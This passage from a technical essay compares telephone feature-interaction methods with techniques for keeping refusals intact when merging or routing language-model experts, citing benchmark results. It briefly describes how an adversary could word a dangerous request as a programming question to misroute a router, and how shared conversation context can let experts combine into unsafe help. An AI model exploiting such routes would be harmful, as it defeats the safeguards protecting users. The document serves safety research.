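### Putting features in a fixed order

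Zave and the software engineer Michael Jackson devised one such design, Distributed Feature Composition, in 1996. Each feature is a separate program, called a box. The network sets up every call as a chain of boxes, one for each feature that applies to the caller or the person called. A box communicates only by exchanging standard call signals with its neighbours in the chain. If it has nothing to do, it passes the signals on unchanged, so a designer can add a feature without rewriting the others.

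The order of the boxes settles many conflicts. In the voice mail example, a blocked caller hears ringing and then leaves a message. If the call reaches the blocking box first, that box never passes it on, so voice mail never starts. In another of Zave's examples, a subscriber wants calls from certain people forwarded, but a "quiet time" feature asks callers whether the matter is urgent and disconnects those who say no. Putting forwarding before quiet time fixes this.

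The design worked in practice. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, a history of the project, the team delivered eleven advanced features for the first customer trial of an AT&T internet telephone service within two months of starting. The service later had 100,000 customers.

But someone still has to choose the order. Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, point out that n features have up to n! possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten features. They also object that such rules usually let one feature take effect and block the rest.

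### Feature managers that work during the call

A feature manager is a program in the network that monitors calls and intervenes when features conflict. The simplest kind needs no information about the features. Calder and colleagues describe one by Marples and Magill, which counts it as an interaction whenever more than one feature responds to the same event. If call waiting and call forwarding both respond when a call reaches a busy line, the manager undoes their actions, works out the possible resolutions and picks one by a simple precedence rule.

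This rule would probably miss the call from A to B that ends at C. The dialled number triggers A's screening and the busy line triggers B's forwarding, so no single event triggers both.

Other managers use tables of which features conflict, or first observe each feature alone in a test network. In Calder and colleagues' review, managers with advance information made the best decisions. But competing companies keep the details of their features private, and a table of feature pairs grows much faster than the number of features. Without that information, a manager often can't tell what the users would want, and many designs end the call. Calder and colleagues thought this might be reasonable, since losing a call does little harm and a cleverer resolution could still confuse people.

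Calder and colleagues found only two apparent industrial uses of run-time methods. The methods slow down a live network, and many require expensive changes to its architecture. The researchers could only speculate that companies hadn't adopted them more widely because engineers had managed to deal with the interactions they met at the design stage, and because changing the network had cost too much.

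### Taking the safest value

Cars have a similar problem, because several features can control the same brakes or throttle. Bocovich and Atlee solve this by writing one rule for each thing the features control, instead of one for each pair of features. A program they call a resolver applies the rule, combining all the requests for, say, the car's acceleration into a single value.

Suppose cruise control requests an acceleration of +1, speed-limit control requests −1, and a feature that keeps a safe distance requests −3. The resolver for acceleration considers safety features before convenience features and takes the lowest value among them, so the car slows at −3. Nobody had to foresee this three-way conflict. Adding a new safety feature only requires assigning it to the right category, without changing the rule.

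Bocovich and Atlee tried this on 24 features from an industrial partner. The features form 276 pairs, but they shared control of only six variables, so six resolvers were enough. The steering resolver averages the requests. The brake-pressure resolver normally takes the highest safety request, but if the car is swaying, it averages the safety requests because several features may be trying to steady the car.

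The resolver doesn't always choose the lowest requested acceleration. The driver's requests override all others, so if the driver presses the accelerator, the resolver ignores the request for −3. A real carmaker would have to make these choices carefully, but Bocovich and Atlee say that the correctness of the choices didn't matter for their purpose, which was to show that engineers could express such rules.

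The resolvers also work independently, even though one variable can affect another, as brake pressure affects acceleration. *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee, 2016) extended the method to linked variables and tested it on 15 features in a driving simulator.

Developers could use a similar rule for language models by sending each prompt to every expert separately and refusing if any of them refuses. The system would then refuse at least as often as its most cautious expert. In the earlier example, where expert A failed on prompts 1 to 10 and expert B on prompts 11 to 20, the system would refuse all 1,000 prompts. It would also stop a chemistry expert's knowledge from reaching a user through an expert that refuses less often, because the chemistry expert would refuse the request.

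However, unnecessary refusals add up too. If ten experts each refuse a different 2% of harmless requests, the system refuses 20%. It also has to run all ten experts for every prompt, so it loses the main advantage of merging. Still, this may be better than any of the merging rules when there are few experts and the subject is high-risk.

### Training adapters for separate directions

Other methods are designed to keep the experts from interfering with each other inside a single merged model. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* proposes one called OSRM (Orthogonal Subspaces for Robust model Merging), which developers have to apply before training. A second adapter changes a layer's output by B₂A₂h, where h is the activations arriving from the layer below. If A₂h were zero for every prompt from the first task, the second adapter wouldn't affect that task at this layer.

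OSRM tries to get close to this in three steps:

1. Run sample prompts from the other tasks through the model and record the activations at each layer.
2. Find the directions in which those activations are smallest, and use them as the starting rows of the new adapter's A matrix.
3. Train the adapter as usual.

If the other tasks' activations typically measure 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, an adapter that responds only to the second direction disturbs those tasks one-twentieth as much as an adapter with the same B that responds only to the first. Unlike ordinary orthogonality, this accounts for the activations an adapter will receive.

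The activations usually extend in every direction, so the disturbance can't be exactly zero. Freezing A at its starting value would minimize the disturbance, but this made adapters noticeably worse at their own tasks. A was therefore left trainable, and training moved it by up to about 14%.

Across eight language-understanding tasks, OSRM raised the average score after task-vector addition from 70.0 to 76.6 with RoBERTa-large, an older language model, and from 53.0 to 55.8 with T5-large. The separate RoBERTa-large experts averaged about 88 with or without OSRM. With T5-large, the score on one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, fell from 44.9 to 28.9 despite the higher average. An average improvement could hide a loss of refusals in the same way.

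The eight tasks don't include refusing harmful requests. A developer could add such requests to the samples in step 1, so that a mathematics adapter starts in directions that harmful requests hardly use. This seems worth trying, but it would only reduce the disturbance for requests like those in the sample. An adapter can also change the activations that reach later layers, where the recorded samples would no longer be accurate. And someone who downloads a finished adapter can't choose where its training started.

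### Protecting the important weights

Merging rules such as TIES resolve conflicts after training, but TIES takes no account of which weights matter for refusals.

Ma, Liu and colleagues designed LED-Merging to identify important weights by more than the size of their changes. The name stands for its steps, which are location, election and disjoint merging:

1. **Location.** For each expert, take sample questions and answers from its task. Multiply each weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the weight matters. Do this for both the base model and the expert.
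2. **Election.** Keep only the weights that rank near the top in both models.
3. **Disjoint merging.** If two experts have chosen the same weight, neither may change it. Add the remaining changes to the base model.

The chat model's samples concern safety, so the method can protect a small change that affects refusals. But when changes to a weight conflict, the method leaves that weight at its base value, which removes the protective change along with the conflicting one.

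This table shows results for three experts built on Llama-3-8B and for merges of all three. The harmful-response rates come from HarmBench. Model Stock is an older merging rule that uses the geometry of the fine-tuned models to estimate a good central point between them.

| Model | Harmful responses (%) | School maths solved (%) | Programming solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.50 | 81.05 | 1.00 |
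| Mathematics expert | 42.00 | 79.00 | Not tested |
| Coding expert | 61.25 | Not tested | 33.60 |
| Task-vector addition | 32.00 | 13.12 | 21.80 |
| TIES | 41.25 | 53.01 | 50.20 |
| Model Stock | 23.25 | 52.92 | 47.80 |
| LED-Merging | 20.75 | 52.39 | 44.60 |

LED-Merging halved the harmful-response rate compared with TIES and solved nearly as many maths problems. But a developer might reasonably question the value of this merge, because the chat model alone solved 81% of the maths problems and every merge solved far fewer, even though the merges included a mathematics expert. Model Stock also did almost as well as LED-Merging on HarmBench without any step meant for safety, although LED-Merging had a clearer lead on a second safety test, SORRY-Bench (10.44% against 17.78%).

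The Mistral merge shows a similar trade-off. Its harmful-response rate was 16% with LED-Merging and 62% with TIES. But the LED-Merging model solved only 50.3% of the maths problems, about the same as the chat model (50.2%) and far below the maths expert (75.4%). It may be safer partly because it keeps less of the expert.

### Repairing only the layers that drifted

*SafeMERGE* repairs a fine-tuned expert one layer at a time. It needs a second adapter, trained on harmful requests with safe replies, which a developer can reuse for other experts. *SafeMERGE* describes these steps:

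1. In each layer, subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version. The difference shows the directions in which safety training changed the layer.
2. Project the expert's update onto those directions, and calculate the cosine similarity between the original update and the projection.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, replace the update with a weighted average of itself and the safety adapter's update. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

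The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on school mathematics. The next table gives the percentage of maths problems solved and the percentage of harmful replies on the DirectHarm test before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after the repair.

| Model | Maths before | Maths after tuning | Maths after repair | Harm before | Harm after tuning | Harm after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
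| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

These trade-offs are much better than LED-Merging's, but the problem was easier because each repaired model had to do only one new task and the developers had a safety adapter made for the purpose. The best threshold varied by model, and the researchers seem to have found it with the same tests, so a developer who used one fixed value might get slightly worse results.

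When the researchers selected layers by the distance between updates instead of by direction, Llama-3.1's maths score fell to 42.1% and its rate of harmful replies was still 17.4%. They also tried TIES for the averaging in step 3. It worked for Llama-2 on mathematics but failed on a medical task and on the other three models. A plain weighted average was reliable.

A developer merging several experts could apply the same check to the combined update, which would at least include any erosion that adds up across them. The check would still miss a combination of knowledge and willingness, because it compares the update with past safety training and doesn't test the merged model's replies.

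### Applying safety last

Adding a safety task vector last does not give it priority over the others, because a sum is the same in any order. In a telephone network, by contrast, a feature's position can let it override other features. When combining models, order matters only if the last step depends on the weights it starts from, as both *SafeMERGE* and further training do.

A developer can train the finished merge on harmful requests paired with refusals. Ma, Liu and colleagues object that this takes labelled data and computing power, and that it treats symptoms without explaining which weights conflicted. The first objection is fair, especially since each new merge needs its own training. But because the training acts on the combined model, it can correct a harmful interaction even when nobody understands the cause, provided that the training requests reveal it.

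Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use a cheaper final step that needs no safety data. They average the fine-tuned expert with the aligned model it came from. Written out, this is

(1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁ = θ₀ + λτ₁

so it amounts to lowering the expert's mixing weight. The effect can be large. After fine-tuning on conversations between patients and doctors, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful replies to 38.85% of one set of dangerous requests, up from 1.22%. Averaging brought this down to 4.06% and kept the whole improvement on the medical task. On Gemma-2B the harmful-reply rate fell only from 7.03% to 4.60%.

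By contrast, in the blends by Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 10% of the base model's weights removed most of the safety gain. The instruction-tuned model's task vector contained the safety training in those blends, so a lower mixing weight weakened the protection, whereas Farn and colleagues started with a model that was already safe and the task vector made it less safe.

Harmful replies increased with the expert's mixing weight, and Farn and colleagues found the best balance at around 0.5 to 0.6. They chose the weights by performance on the medical task alone, and the models merged with SLERP and DARE still gave harmful replies to 24% and 23% of the requests, respectively. A developer who has any safety prompts should use them when choosing the weight.

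### Keeping the experts apart

A developer can also leave the adapters unmerged and use a router, a program that chooses which adapter to apply to each prompt. If the router applies exactly one adapter, at the strength evaluators tested, every answer comes from a model they have tested. Any harmful answer to a single question is then one that an expert would also give on its own.

A router can still combine the experts' failures. With ten experts that each refuse 99% of harmful requests, a router that always picked the wrong one could bring the refusal rate down to 90%. The average router should do better, but an adversary can look for prompts that it sends to the wrong expert. For example, a dangerous request worded as a programming question might go to the coding expert instead of the refusal expert.

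Many routers blend several adapters. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) describes a family of trained routers that set the blending weights for each query. This is a form of merging in which the weights change with every prompt, so a safety test of one blend is weak evidence about the next. Developers generally have to retrain or update such a router when they add an adapter. Other routers need no training and score the adapters directly, for example by how strongly each one changes the model's activations.

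Those scores could be used to build something like Marples and Magill's manager. If two adapters both scored highly for the same prompt, the system could treat this as a conflict and fall back on the base model. The loss would be one poorer answer, comparable to the loss of one telephone call. This approach would also share the manager's weakness, because two adapters can contribute to a harmful result without ever both scoring highly for the same prompt.

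Long conversations make unsafe interactions between experts more likely. Suppose a chemistry expert answers a harmless question, and the router sends the next question to a highly compliant chat expert. The chat expert now has the chemistry answer in its context and may use it to give unsafe help that it couldn't have given alone. This can happen even when the experts' weights are separate, because they share the conversation text. Tests with single questions won't reveal this kind of interaction.

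### A safety adapter with a gate

*CLEAR* (2026) uses routing for a narrower purpose, to decide how strongly to apply one safety adapter. A small network called a gate reads the model's activations on the prompt and produces a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then uses the weights

W + gΔW

where ΔW is the safety adapter's update. The gate learns from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, with extra weight on deceptive ones, and the adapter learns only from harmful prompts with safe replies. A harmless question should therefore get an answer from something very close to the original model.

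On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this cut the rate of harmful compliance on HarmBench from 32.3% to 0.5%. The model solved 73.5% of the school maths problems, about seven percentage points more than when the researchers applied safety training to every prompt. (Ma, Liu and colleagues measured 21.5% for the same unmodified model on the same benchmark, so figures from different papers aren't directly comparable.)

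Unlike a fixed merge, a gate can give a safety adapter priority only when it seems to be needed, much as call forwarding takes priority only when a line is busy. It does this by strengthening the adapter for those requests. In principle, this works against every route to failure, including the combination of knowledge and willingness, as long as the gate detects that the request is harmful.

The method has two weak points. First, it calculates g once, from the prompt, and keeps that value for the whole reply, so it can't adjust if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a dangerous answer. Second, *CLEAR* trains the gate and the safety adapter on a frozen model. If a developer merges a chemistry expert into that model, the gate will receive different activations and the safety adapter will act on different weights. The gate could then interact with the chemistry expert as any other expert might,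 so the developer needs to test the merged model too.

### Mixing the data instead of the models

The last alternative, for a developer with access to all the data, is to mix it and train one model instead of separate experts. The developer can then test the finished model's safety directly rather than infer it from the parts. Training also adjusts the model to conflicts between the tasks as they arise, at least on prompts like those in the data.

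The comparisons so far don't show that mixing data works better than merging models. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* compared 3 ways of mixing data with 12 ways of merging for making a model helpful, honest and harmless at once, and merging generally did better. The paper's own merging rule improved on data mixing by 2–5% and on other merging rules by 1–3%. This rule breaks each task vector into components, gives more weight to experts with unusually large changes, and keeps more components in some layers than in others. Stray weight changes did more damage as the number of merged models rose from 3 to 12, so the advantage may not hold for large merges.

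*SafeMERGE* tests refusals more directly, comparing its layer-by-layer repair with other methods, one of which adds safety examples to the task's training data. For Llama-3.1 on mathematics, 28.3% of replies were harmful with no protection, 12.5% with the added examples and 8.8% with the repair. For Llama-2 on a medical task, the added examples hardly helped, lowering the rate from 12.5% to 12.2%, while the repair lowered it to 8.1%.

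Both papers promote a merging method, and a team that put the same effort into choosing its data might get a different result. But the choice often depends more on access to the training data than on performance, and a company with the data must retrain whenever it adds a task.

### What the methods have yet to face

The experiments differ in which failures they could have prevented and in whether the experts were safe to begin with:

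| Method | Route to failure it addresses | Main cost | Experts in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRM | One adapter disturbing another's prompts | Samples from the other tasks before training | Eight language tasks, with no refusal test |
| LED-Merging | A large update outweighing a protective one | Sample data, gradients and some lost ability | Included experts with harmful-response rates of 42% and 61% |
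| *SafeMERGE* | Erosion within one expert | A safety adapter and an unaligned version of the model | One weakened expert at a time |
| Averaging with the base model | Erosion | Weaker task skills and weaker protection from experts | One weakened expert at a time |
| *CLEAR* | Any route, if the gate recognises the request | Training a gate, and an extra pass through each prompt | Two chat models, with no task experts |
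| Mixing data | Conflicts that appear in the training data | All the data, and retraining for each new task | Data for three alignment goals, with no separate experts to check |

None of these tests used experts that each passed a safety check but failed it when merged. Most of the evidence is about repairing a model that was already unsafe, which is useful but easier to arrange. To test prevention properly, researchers would need a collection of ordinary expert pairs that fail only in combination, like the telephone benchmark of known interactions. They could then test each method on the same pairs and measure how many failures it removed and how much it reduced the model's abilities. Until such a collection exists, developers can use these methods to lower the risk but will still have to test the resulting model.
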